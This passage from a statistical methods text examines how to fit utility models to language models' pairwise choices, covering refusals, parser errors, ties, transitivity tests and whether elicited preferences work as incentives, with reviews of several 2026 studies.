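so that the agent withholds half of its acceptances at 60 points and 95% of them at 90. After dropping the refusals, the odds of the points are

exp((x − 50)/10)/(1 + exp((x − 60)/10)).

The odds reach 1 at 54.6 points. As the offer rises further, they approach e, or about 2.7, so the share levels off at 0.73.

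A logit curve has no such plateau. If the researcher asks equally often at offers from 10 to 90 points, in steps of 10, a logit fitted to the remaining answers gives an indifference point of 57.6 and a noise scale of 14. This indifference point is further from 50 than the offer at which the observed curve crosses one half. Plotting the observed shares against the fitted curve would reveal the problem here, though not when refusal rates are constant.

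Constant refusal rates are easier to correct for. At a very high offer the agent would almost always take the points, so its refusal rate is close to r₁. At a very low offer the rate is close to r₀. The researcher can measure both and subtract ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)) from the observed log-odds. But if the refusal rate rises with the offer, this correction produces a large error. At 90 points the agent above refuses 94% of the time, and treating this as a constant r₁ would move the indifference point from 54.6 to about 23.

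### Parser errors and cut-off replies

A parser can also record a choice that the model did not make. If it swaps the two options in a share e of replies, whichever option the model named, the recorded share is

e + (1 − 2e)P.

This flattens the curve without moving the midpoint. With an error rate of 5%, the recorded share at 90 points is 0.93 instead of 0.98, which lowers the log-odds from 4 to 2.6. A logit fitted to the same range of offers gives a noise scale of 13 instead of 10.

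A parsing error that favors one label shifts the indifference point. Suppose "A" stands for the task, and 10% of the agent's replies open with "A difficult choice" before they name an option. A parser that takes the first capital letter as the answer records all of these as choices of the task. The recorded share taking the points is then 0.9P, and the indifference point is 52.2. If "A" stands for the points, it is 47.8. Averaging the shares over both labelings gives 0.05 + 0.9P, the same curve as a symmetric error of 5%, which puts the indifference point back at 50 but reduces the slope.

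A researcher can measure the error rate by reading a random sample of replies and comparing them with the parser's output. The sample should cover the whole range of offers, because the wording of replies may change with the offer. If the parser misreads both choices at the same rate e, the corrected share is (recorded share − e)/(1 − 2e). At 60 points, the recorded share is 0.708 and the corrected share is 0.731.

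Cut-off replies don't bias the fitted curve if the chance of a cut-off depends only on the offer, because the answers left at each offer are then a random subset. But if arguments for one option tend to be longer, cut-offs can shift the curve as refusals do. Losing 40% of the replies that would have taken the points and 10% of the others moves the indifference point to 54.1. If close decisions take longer to reason through, cut-offs may also be common near the indifference point, where answers provide the most information about its location.

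### Refusal as a third option

Instead of dropping refusals, a researcher can add refusal to the menu and fit a multinomial logit, with utilities in units of the noise scale:

P(refuse) = exp(V_refuse)/(exp(V_points) + exp(V_task) + exp(V_refuse)).

The utility of refusing can have its own intercept and slope on the offer. When r₁ is 0.5 and r₀ is 0, this model fits the agent's answers exactly and gives an indifference point of 56.9. Dropping refusals gives the same point because, under Luce's rule, removing an option doesn't change the odds between the others.

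A second model fits the same answers just as well. It assumes that the agent first chooses between the task and the points, then refuses half the times it has chosen the points. More answers in this format can't distinguish the two models, because they predict identical shares for the task, the points and refusal. But if the agent couldn't refuse, the multinomial logit predicts that it would be indifferent at 56.9 points, and the second model predicts 50.

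The right figure to report depends on how it will be used. Someone deploying the agent where it can refuse may want all three probabilities rather than an indifference point. Estimating how much the agent values the task requires evidence about the refusals.

### Models for ties

Neutral replies such as "both are equally good" suggest a different structure, since they should be most common when the utilities are close. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1967 by adding a band of indifference. The chooser names an option only if the noisy difference in utility exceeds a threshold h. If d is the true difference in favor of the points, in units of the noise scale,

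P(points) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − h))) and P(task) = 1/(1 + exp(d + h)),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed giving a tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' strengths s₁ and s₂:

P(tie) = ν√(s₁s₂)/(s₁ + s₂ + ν√(s₁s₂)).

The table compares the models for the agent with h = 1, a band of 10 points on either side, and ν = 1.72, which gives the same share of ties at 50 points.

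| Offer | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Log-odds after dropping ties | Ties, Davidson | Log-odds after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.04 | 5.0 | 0.19 | 4 |

Both models keep the indifference point at 50. Under Davidson's model, dropping the ties also gives the correct slope. Under Rao and Kupper's, dropping them makes the curve too steep, with a noise scale of 6.8 points near the midpoint, while counting them as half makes it too flat, with a noise scale of 12.7. The number of ties at extreme offers shows which model fits better. If the agent still calls the options equal in a fifth of its replies at 90 points, a narrow band of indifference can't explain those ties.

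Neither choice model suits refusals that depend on the subject of the question. If a language model refused every comparison of human lives, the options in each comparison would appear to have nearly equal utility.

### A share of random answers

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, observe that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical situations, and may then say that they are picking at random. They therefore write the choice probability as

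a/2 + (1 − a)p,

where a is the share of answers decided by a fair coin and p is the Bradley-Terry probability. In their main model, which combines several rankings of the options, each ranking has its own value of a.

Random answers put a floor and a ceiling on the curve. If a is 0.2, the agent takes the points between 10% and 90% of the time, however extreme the offer. An ordinary logit fitted to offers from 10 to 90 points would give a noise scale of 16.7 instead of 10, because it can fit the surprising answers at 10 and 90 points only by making every choice noisier. The choices also limit how large a can be. If the agent's true share for any menu is 0.99, a is at most 0.02.

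Psychophysicists, who measure how people perceive physical stimuli, use a more general version. An observer who blinks during a flash has to guess, and Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill showed in 2001 that ignoring even a few such lapses can bias the fitted curve. Their formula has a separate floor γ and a separate gap λ below 1:

γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x).

This version can handle the agent's refusals. When r₁ is 0.5 and refusals are counted as choices of the task, the curve is 0.5P, which is this form with γ = 0 and λ = 0.5. Fitting it recovers the original indifference point of 50 and noise scale of 10. But this again assumes that the agent chooses first and then withholds a constant share of its acceptances.

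The formula that Chawla and colleagues use has no term for missing answers. Before fitting, their program discards any reply that doesn't name one of the two randomly assigned labels. The estimate of a therefore includes replies from models that say they are picking at random and then pick, but excludes plain refusals. They also used a set of human judgments of jokes in which raters could say that neither joke was funnier, and kept only the decisive ratings. They report that the number of usable replies can vary slightly between pairs, which suggests that few were missing.

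### Selection models and bounds

Econometricians face the same problem when they observe wages only for people who work. James Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, adds a second equation for whether an observation appears at all. For the agent, it would be

take the points if d + e > 0,
give an answer if w + u > 0,

where w contains whatever affects the willingness to answer, and the random terms e and u may be correlated. If they are uncorrelated, dropping the refusals is harmless. A negative correlation means that the agent tends to withhold its answer when it leans towards the points.

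The correlation is hard to estimate unless w includes a variable that affects whether the agent answers but not which option it would choose. Such a variable is hard to find in surveys of people. With a language model, the researcher can try to create one by adding a sentence such as "You must pick one" to a random half of the prompts.

Suppose the extra sentence reduces r₁ from 0.5 to 0.1. After dropping refusals, the indifference point falls from 56.9 to 51.1. The worst-case bounds also become useful. The lower bound is now 0.9P, which crosses one half at 52.2 points, so the indifference point must lie between 50 and 52.2. Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys with missing answers. In general,

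share naming the option ≤ true share ≤ share naming it + share naming neither,

and the width of the interval is simply the share of missing answers.

All this assumes that the extra sentence does not change the choice. It might, for example, push the agent towards a default label, which is a reason to randomize option order within each version of the prompt. Reporting the bounds for both versions takes no extra work and requires no assumption about which agents refuse.

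### Probability outside the menu in practice

The bounds can be applied to the portfolio experiment, where Buchanan and Foster measured how often each model's next token was not a label. The table shows the results for the four models with the most probability outside the menu under at least one wording.

| Model | Main wording | Compact wording | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 24.2% | 23.7% | 33.0% |
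| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 9.8% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

For most closed models, the corresponding figure is the share of sampled replies that the parser could not read. It was 3.6% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 3.0% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.2% or less for the others.

Buchanan and Foster exclude invalid replies from the likelihood, and so assume that these replies are equally common whichever option the model would have chosen. This assumption hardly matters for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Even if all its invalid replies stood for the same choice, the point at which it is indifferent between two portfolios would move by only about a quarter of a percentage point of expected return. For Llama 3.1 (70B), that point could move by up to about 4 percentage points in either direction, which is a large uncertainty when the portfolios' returns range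 from 2% to 18%.

The worst case is unlikely if the missing probability belongs to formatting, such as an asterisk before the letter. With an open-weight model the researcher can check by adding the asterisk to the prompt and reading the next token:

P(points) = P("B") + P("\*")·P("B" | "\*").

Suppose the agent gives "B", the points option, a probability of 0.55, "A" 0.20 and an asterisk 0.25. If we ignore the asterisk and rescale the other two to sum to 1, the probability of choosing the points is 0.73. But if "B" follows the asterisk only 40% of the time, the correct probability is 0.65. If the log-odds were off by the same amount at every offer, the indifference point would be about 54 instead of 50.

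The fit for Llama 3.1 (8B) used only 200 of the 680 estimation menus, while the fits for the other open-weight models used all of them. Buchanan and Foster say the 200 were what remained after filtering for parsing and for probability outside the menu. That explanation is puzzling, because the 70B version put far more probability outside the menu, yet its fit used all 680. With randomly selected menus, the fit for the 8B model also used all 680, and its estimated risk aversion was about 5% higher, so the missing menus probably had little effect on the estimate.

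Fine-tuning can nearly eliminate responses outside the answer labels. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a chosen level of risk aversion with an objective that also penalized probability outside the labels, and that probability fell below 1%. This makes estimation easier, but it also removes responses that could indicate that a question has no good answer.

The same concern applies to prompts that require a single letter, such as those of Mazeika and colleagues. In describing their procedure, they do not say how they treat a reply that names neither letter. The rule could matter for sensitive pairs, such as saving a child from terminal illness against saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. Suppose a model picks one outcome 12 times out of 20, picks the other 3 times and refuses 5 times. The recorded share for the first outcome is 0.80 if the program drops the refusals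 and 0.73 if it counts each refusal as half a choice for each outcome. If it counts refusals this way for every pair that includes one sensitive outcome, that outcome's shares all move towards one half, and the fit may give it a larger variance.

### What changes when "it depends" is on the menu

A model can give few invalid replies without having a preference. In Wasson and colleagues' moral comparisons, the two labels received nearly all the probability, but the prompt asked for only a label. When Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also offered 24 language models the answers "equal" and "depends", many of the models used them most of the time.

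The experiment compares stated preferences, which are answers to abstract questions, with revealed preferences, which are choices in described situations. It uses 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity. The stated-preference test has 1,200 questions about which of two values should take priority, covering every pair in both orders and five wordings. The revealed-preference test has 3,000 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. The models ran at temperature zero, and another language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted their replies into the four kinds of answer.

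The share of neutral answers to the abstract questions ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. The share also varied widely in the dilemmas, where Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly chose an action, while versions of Mistral 3 (8B) were almost always neutral.

Mahajan and colleagues drop the neutral answers, rank the values by the decisive ones, and correlate each model's two rankings:

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings | Relation to capability in 16 models |
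|---|---|---|
| In neither part | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 (405B) | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| In the abstract questions only | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 (405B) | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

The last column shows the rank correlation between this agreement and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The positive result in the middle row is tentative because it is one of three tests, and an ordinary correlation on the same data is not significant (0.42, p = 0.11).

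Mahajan and colleagues conclude that allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions filters out weak preferences, so the remaining answers better predict the choices in the dilemmas. This is plausible and fits a model with a band of indifference, in which the chooser names an option only when the difference is large. But the questions with neutral answers used five standardized wordings, while the baseline follows an earlier benchmark's protocol, with more varied wordings. Some of the improvement may come from the more uniform wording.

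The drop in the last row is weaker evidence about values because the 16 values are ranked from few decisive answers. A model that is neutral 99% of the time gives about 12 decisive answers to the abstract questions and 30 to the dilemmas. Rankings based on so few answers would correlate poorly even if the model's underlying priorities were the same in both parts. Mahajan and colleagues also call the correlation an unreliable summary in this case.

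Even at the lowest neutral rate, 48.2%, the bounds are wide. If the decisive answers for a pair of values split evenly, the true split could be anywhere from 26–74 to 74–26. Without an assumption about the neutral answers, a researcher could tell which value the model favors only if more than 96% of the decisive answers agreed.

Option order may also have inflated the neutral rates. In every wording, "equal" is option C and "depends" is option D, so a model that favors the last option or the letter D would appear undecided. Swapping the two values does not correct for this, because the neutral answers remain C and D. Rotating all four options would separate a preference for the last position from neutrality.

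"It depends" is a sensible reply when a model is asked whether privacy or security should generally take priority. A dilemma supplies some of the missing detail, so a neutral reply to one is harder to attribute to a vague question. Gemma 3 (4B) called the two actions in a dilemma equal about 70% of the time.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the stated rankings obtained from their decisive answers. They put each model's ranking in its instructions, told it to prioritize the higher value in any conflict, and reran the dilemmas. Agreement between stated and revealed rankings rose modestly in a few models and fell in many others, including all the Claude models. Either the instruction is a weak way to steer choices among 16 values, or a strict ranking poorly describes preferences that were mostly neutral.

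Asking the same question with and without a neutral answer can show which choices the neutral answers replaced. Suppose the agent takes 60 points in 73% of forced choices and chooses the task in the other 27%. With a neutral answer available, it takes the points 37% of the time, chooses the task 27% of the time and stays neutral otherwise. The task's share has not changed, so all the neutral answers replaced acceptances of the points. In the earlier notation, r₁ is 1 − 0.37/0.73, or about 0.5, and r₀ is 1 − 0.27/0.27, or 0. This calculation assumes that removing the neutral answer does not change the agent's preference. If either rate is clearly negative, that assumption is wrong.

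## Whether one utility function plus noise fits the choices

Correcting for order, labels and refusals makes sense only if a single set of utilities underlies a language model's answers. Chawla and colleagues argue that the answers instead mix several rankings of the same options, each internally consistent, and that a single fitted scale averages over these rankings.

Mixing rankings can produce cycles. Suppose the invented agent ranks three options as task, points, coupon in a third of its answers, as points, coupon, task in another third, and as coupon, task, points in the rest. It then chooses the task over the points, the points over the coupon, and the coupon over the task, each two thirds of the time. No set of utilities gives these shares, however much noise the analyst adds. Condorcet described the same paradox for votes in 1785.

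Language models could plausibly have cyclic preferences because they learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values and then from the feedback of many annotators. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which GPT-OSS 20B was asked which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete.

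### A test that assumes no particular curve

The experiment tests seven open-weight models on four tasks: comparing city populations, isotope half-lives, the funniness of jokes, and people in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars. Each task has 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders.

The test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a chooser takes i over j and j over k at least half the time each, then

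P(i over k) ≥ max(P(i over j), P(j over k)).

Under strong stochastic transitivity, if a language model chooses A over B with a share of 0.7 and B over C with a share of 0.8, it must choose A over C with a share of at least 0.8. A share of 0.65 would break this rule by 0.15, even though the majority preferences form no cycle. The logit and Thurstone's Case V always obey the rule because they add noise with the same distribution to every option, so a wider utility gap means a higher share.

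To allow for sampling error, Chawla and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute each item's average share of wins against all the others, known as its Borda count.
2. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's share from the difference between the two Borda counts. It can have any shape that never falls and passes through one half at zero.
3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve with the real number of answers per pair, and compute the average shortfall from the rule in each.
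4. Compare the shortfall in the real data with the simulated ones.

The Borda counts are used to approximate utilities. This approximation was derived for utilities that lie close together, so it is less reliable for a model that picks the same option nearly every time on most pairs.

The test rejected a single ordering in nearly all cases. It also rejected one within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, for all 27 model-task combinations listed. The violations vary widely in size. The median excess over the simulated shortfall is a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine. The paper is unclear about how many triples break the rule. For DeepSeek-R1 on city populations, the figure is 5.7% in the main text and 42% in an appendix.

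The controls do not correct for label bias. The published algorithm draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them in all of that pair's prompts. If a model tends to choose one letter over the other, the pair's log-odds shift by a constant that swapping the order of the options does not remove. Suppose three options have utilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, with a noise scale of 1. The log-odds are 0.2 for the first over the second, 0.2 for the second over the third, and 0.4 for the first over the third. Label biases of 0.5 could change these to 0.7, 0.7 and −0.1, creating a cycle even though a single utility function underlies the choices. Redrawing the letters for every prompt would avoid the problem.

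### Unequal variances break the same rule

Chawla and colleagues write that all random-utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity. That is true if the noise has the same distribution for every option, but the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each outcome its own variance. For example, if three options have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, the first beats the second with probability 0.92, the second beats the third with probability 0.63, and the first beats the third with probability 0.74. Strong transitivity requires the last probability to be at least 0.92, so this example violates it by 0.18 without any mixture.

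The invented agent shows the same pattern with the standard deviations used earlier, 17 for the task and 2 for each sum of points. It chooses 60 points over 55 in 96% of answers and 55 points over the task in 61%, but 60 points over the task in only 72%. The last percentage is lower than the first because the agent knows that 60 points is more than 55 but is unsure what the task is worth.

A Thurstonian model still can't fit everything. Write dᵢⱼ for the standard deviation of the difference between two utilities. The model converts the outer pair into

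z₁₃ = ((μ₁ − μ₂) + (μ₂ − μ₃))/d₁₃,

and d₁₃ is never more than d₁₂ + d₂₃. It follows that z₁₃ is at least as large as the smaller of z₁₂ and z₂₃, so the outer share must be at least as large as the smaller of the other two. In the example, 0.74 passes because it exceeds 0.63, whereas 0.55 would have ruled the model out. This weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, would have been a fairer test of the Thurstonian fits.

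Majority cycles, in which each option beats the next more than half the time, rule out both versions. Chawla and colleagues do not report how often these cycles occur. In the portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster, they appeared in at most 4.3% of the scored triples for eleven of the twelve models and in 14.3% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku's figure comes from 25 sampled answers per prompt, so some of its cycles may be sampling error. Mazeika and colleagues and Autenrieth also found low cycle rates. Portfolios described by two numbers are easier to rank than moral dilemmas, so the portfolio rates may not hold for dilemmas. But the evidence for unequal noise is much stronger than the evidence that no single ordering exists.

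### What the mixture model adds

In the mixture Bradley-Terry model, each answer starts with a random draw of one ordering, called a component. Component k has weight πₖ and its own utilities Vᵢₖ, and the share of random answers discussed earlier becomes aₖ:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ·[aₖ/2 + (1 − aₖ)/(1 + exp(−(Vᵢₖ − Vⱼₖ)))].

The program allows up to five components and starts from an assumption that favors few. Chawla and colleagues summarize the component weights πₖ as an effective number of components, exp(−Σπₖ·ln πₖ). This number is 2 for two equally weighted components and 1.4 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

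| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

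The four marked fits converged poorly. The program explores possible parameter values in four separate runs, which should settle on the same answer, but for these fits at least one convergence check failed. The two values near 5 also need caution because they are close to the maximum. In tests on simulated data with five true components, the program recovered the smaller components less accurately.

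The results for human votes on the Moral Machine are encouraging. The fitted mixture has one component with 59% of the weight that favors children and pregnant women, another with 26% that favors law-abiding people of high status, and a small third one. Gemma 4's single component resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. A mixture was likely for the human votes, though, because they come from many people.

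On factual tasks, the components look more like mistakes than values. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 ranks it 41st in its dominant component and 3rd in two others with a combined weight of 41%.

The best support for the mixture is how well it predicts held-out pairs. Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the shares for those pairs from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, whether or not that ranking allowed for random answers. A label preference specific to one pair can't help predict another, so the gains are probably not a label effect. But the comparison did not include a Thurstonian model with separate variances, which might have produced some of the same gains.

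The gains also match the component counts poorly. They were small or absent for jokes and populations. The paper attributes this to those fits being close to a single component, but its table shows several components in five of seven models for jokes and in four of seven for populations. Strong transitivity also fails in the eight combinations that have just one component. Among these, OLMo 3 on half-lives has one of the larger excess shortfalls, 0.077, which a mixture of orderings evidently does not explain.

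Even a good fit would not show that the model switches between orderings from one answer to the next. The fit uses only the number of wins in each pair, so it could not distinguish the mixed agent from one that makes each choice independently, preferring the task to the points, the points to the coupon, and the coupon to the task with probability two thirds each. Asking for all three choices in one reply could distinguish them, because the independent agent would give a cycle in a third of its replies and the mixed agent would never give one. But a language model might stay consistent with the choices it has already written in that reply, which would make the result hard to interpret.

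### A dominated third option

Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options do not depend on the rest of the menu, so testing it requires menus of at least three options. Buchanan and Foster tested it by adding a third portfolio to a pair, with a lower return and a higher risk than both. They measured the change D in the log-odds between the original two, after correcting for position. They then converted D into an index, 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), which equals 1 if the odds stay the same. No model's average index was close to 1.

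The index gives a lower bound on the average size of the change. Dividing that by the scale κ expresses it as expected return, which alters the comparison between models:

| Model | Index | Change in log-odds, at least | Equivalent in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 points |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 points |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.6 points |
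| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 0.74 | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 points |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.1 points |

The last column expresses the irrelevant portfolio's effect as an equivalent change in return, in percentage points. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best index and Gemma 4 the worst, but this equivalent is more than twice as large for Llama. Llama's log-odds hardly move because they respond weakly to everything. After fine-tuning towards a known utility, its return equivalent fell to about 0.1 and 0.6 points for the two targets.

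Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias causes these failures, because the index and the scores for identical portfolios "covary strongly". But the correlation is only about 0.24 across the twelve models in their table.

The added option could be a problem for every model discussed so far, because in any random-utility model a new option can only take choices away from the others. A change of 2.7 in the log-odds turns an even split into 94 to 6, which would require the dominated portfolio to take at least 47% of the choices. Allowing unequal variances or a mixture of orderings would not remove this requirement. However, the large changes may come mostly from menus where a lopsided preference became more lopsided. If the log-odds rise from 5.3 to 8, the less popular portfolio's share only has to drop from 0.5% to 0.03%, and a third option chosen 0.5% of the time could explain that.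 The published index does not distinguish these cases, but the choice shares on the larger menus would.

### Stated prices that do not add up

Numerical judgments make it possible to test whether one utility function plus noise fits without assuming a shape for the noise. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a user's preferences. For some questions, the models estimated the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. For others, they saw two priced offers and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

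If the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, the answers must be consistent with each other. Suppose the invented agent values the task at 50 points and a coupon at 30. It should then ask for 20 points on top of the coupon to give up the task. If it asks for 12 instead, the best-fitting values are 47.3 for the task and 32.7 for the coupon, which miss each of the three answers by 2.7 points.

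Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and gave every item its own free value, so the result does not depend on a formula for what makes a good flight. They fitted nine groups of questions per model. For five models, no set of values reproduced the average answers in any group. For Qwen 3.6 (27B), the test rejected the fit in four of the nine groups. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel errors were larger partly because each hotel fit had 3 values to explain 23 averages, while each flight fit had 19 values for 38.

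Most of the inconsistencies were between answers to the two kinds of question. The difference between two stated values disagreed with the directly stated compensation in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but the disagreement was large enough to support opposite choices in only 2% to 12.5%. Comparing one direct answer with the sum of two smaller steps produced fewer disagreements for every model, and almost none that supported opposite choices.

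The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every price, which may be wrong for a user with a tight budget. People also give inconsistent answers when asked about prices in different ways, and the study has no human comparison. The study is good evidence against combining named prices and binary choices in one fit. It is weaker evidence about binary choices alone, which the models could make consistently even if they are poor at naming prices.

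### Accuracy and fit

GPT-4o's held-out accuracy of 92% does not conflict with these rejections, because accuracy only records whether the fit predicts the right winner. The three options with unequal variances show how a bad fit can score perfectly. The table gives the Bradley-Terry model that best fits a large sample of their choices:

| Pair | True probability | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
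| First over second | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Second over third | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| First over third | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Every predicted winner is right, but every probability is off by 0.10. In a long list, most pairs are also too far apart in utility for such errors to change the predicted winner. If 500 outcomes are spread evenly over 25 noise scales, an error of up to one noise scale in each utility gap could flip the prediction for only about 8% of pairs.

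The held-out log-likelihood is more sensitive because it measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are. In this example, the Bradley-Terry fit's expected log-likelihood is 0.03 lower per answer than that of the true probabilities. A likelihood-ratio test on these three options would detect this small difference only about half the time with 20 answers per pair, but almost always with 100. Researchers should hold out whole pairs, because a few held-out answers to a pair already in the fit mostly test sampling error.

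A calibration plot groups pairs by predicted probability and compares the prediction with the observed share. It can miss the problem because errors within a group can cancel. The pairs predicted at 0.82 and 0.84 would fall in the same group, where the average prediction and the average observed share are both 0.83. Plotting the errors separately for each option would show that the fitted probability of choosing the first option is too high against the third and too low against the second.

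Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, provide a formal test for models with the same noise on every option. They fit the utilities to half of each pair's answers and use the other half to measure the misfit. If Y of the n answers in that half favor an option and the fit predicts F, the pair contributes

Y(Y − 1)/(n(n − 1)) + F² − 2F·Y/n.

Each comparison contributes the squared gap between the observed share and the model's prediction, corrected for sampling error. If 8 of 10 answers favor an option and the model predicts 0.72, the squared gap is 0.0064, but the contribution is −0.011 because sampling error alone would produce a larger squared gap on average. The researcher adds up the contributions and compares the total with totals from data simulated under the model.

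When every pair is compared, the smallest typical error the test can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the number of options and the number of answers per pair. Collecting four times as many answers per pair therefore halves it.

Makur and Singh applied the test to human votes on a chatbot leaderboard. With a few chatbots, the test statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10% of random splits of the data. With 21 chatbots, it did so in about 60%, for both the logit and the normal version. They kept track of which response came first, so an order effect would count as misfit. Unequal variances would too, so a rejection doesn't show which richer model to use.

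### Choosing between logit and probit

Changing from logit to probit rarely repairs a poor fit, because the two curves are so similar. If a researcher divided the invented agent's answers equally among offers of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 points and picked whichever model fit better, they would need more than 90,000 answers to pick the right model 95% of the time. With offers of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 points, they would need about 8,000.

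With exact token probabilities, the logit fits if the log-odds rise linearly with the offer, and the probit fits if the corresponding normal deviates do. But this test assumes that each extra point adds the same utility. A logit with a curved utility for points can match the choice probabilities of a probit with a linear one.

Comparing three options in pairs avoids that assumption. If the first option beats the second 88% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often, the logit predicts that the first beats the third 98.2% of the time, and a probit with equal variances predicts 99.1%. Token probabilities can easily distinguish these predictions if label and order effects are smaller than the difference between them.

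Larger menus can distinguish the models with far fewer answers. Suppose the agent chooses the task over 60 points 27% of the time, and the researcher then lists the 60 points as two separate options, paid into differently named accounts. The logit treats the accounts as unrelated options and predicts that the task's share falls to 16%. A probit can give both accounts the same random term, and it then predicts that the share stays at 27%. A few hundred answers would show which prediction is closer.

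## Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour outside the questionnaire

Even if a choice model predicts nearly all of a language model's held-out answers, we may not know which rewards would make the language model work harder. For example, the invented agent chooses 60 points over the task 73% of the time, but we cannot tell from this whether it would write a more careful report for a prize of 60 points than for a prize of 30.

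### Rewards drawn from the model's own ranking

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit Thurstonian utilities in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and political policies. The 28 fits, one for each model in each domain, predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Many of these choices were probably easy, because outcomes in the first three domains also differ in how many lives they save. In GPT-5.4 mini's ranking for religions, for example, the top three outcomes each save 1,000 people and the bottom three each save one.

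The researchers then turned the ranked outcomes into prizes:

1. They draw one outcome from the top third of a model's ranking and one from the bottom third, within the same domain.
2. They tell the model that it is entering a competition, and that a sponsor will fund the outcome if its text is selected as the best. The model writes one text for each outcome, and nothing else in the prompt changes.
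3. Three other language models compare the two texts in both orders without seeing the prizes. The majority picks the better text or declares a tie.

The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, postmortems of technical incidents, and Chinese-to-English translations. The judges compared 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and domain, and reached a decision on 3,865. If the prizes worked as incentives, the text written for the higher-ranked outcome should win clearly more than half of the decided pairs.

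It won 51.2%. The table also shows other comparisons that used the same tasks and judging procedure:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility prize against low-utility prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
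| High-utility prize against the standard prompt | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The win rates by task for the high- and low-utility prizes were 50.2% for essays (interval 44.9–55.6%), 53.8% for grant abstracts (49.5–58.3%), 52.7% for postmortems (48.2–57.3%) and 47.9% for translations (43.1–52.8%).

Zhou and Ackerman also report that none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the high-utility prize. This test is weak because each combination has only about 138 decided pairs on average, so a win rate of about 64% is needed for significance after correcting for 28 tests. Even the "world-class" wording, which won 61.2% overall, had a significant advantage in only 10 combinations. The pooled result is more informative. The upper end of its interval is 0.14 in log-odds, compared with 1.20 for the exhortation, so any effect of the prizes is probably at most an eighth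 as large.

### Choosing and working

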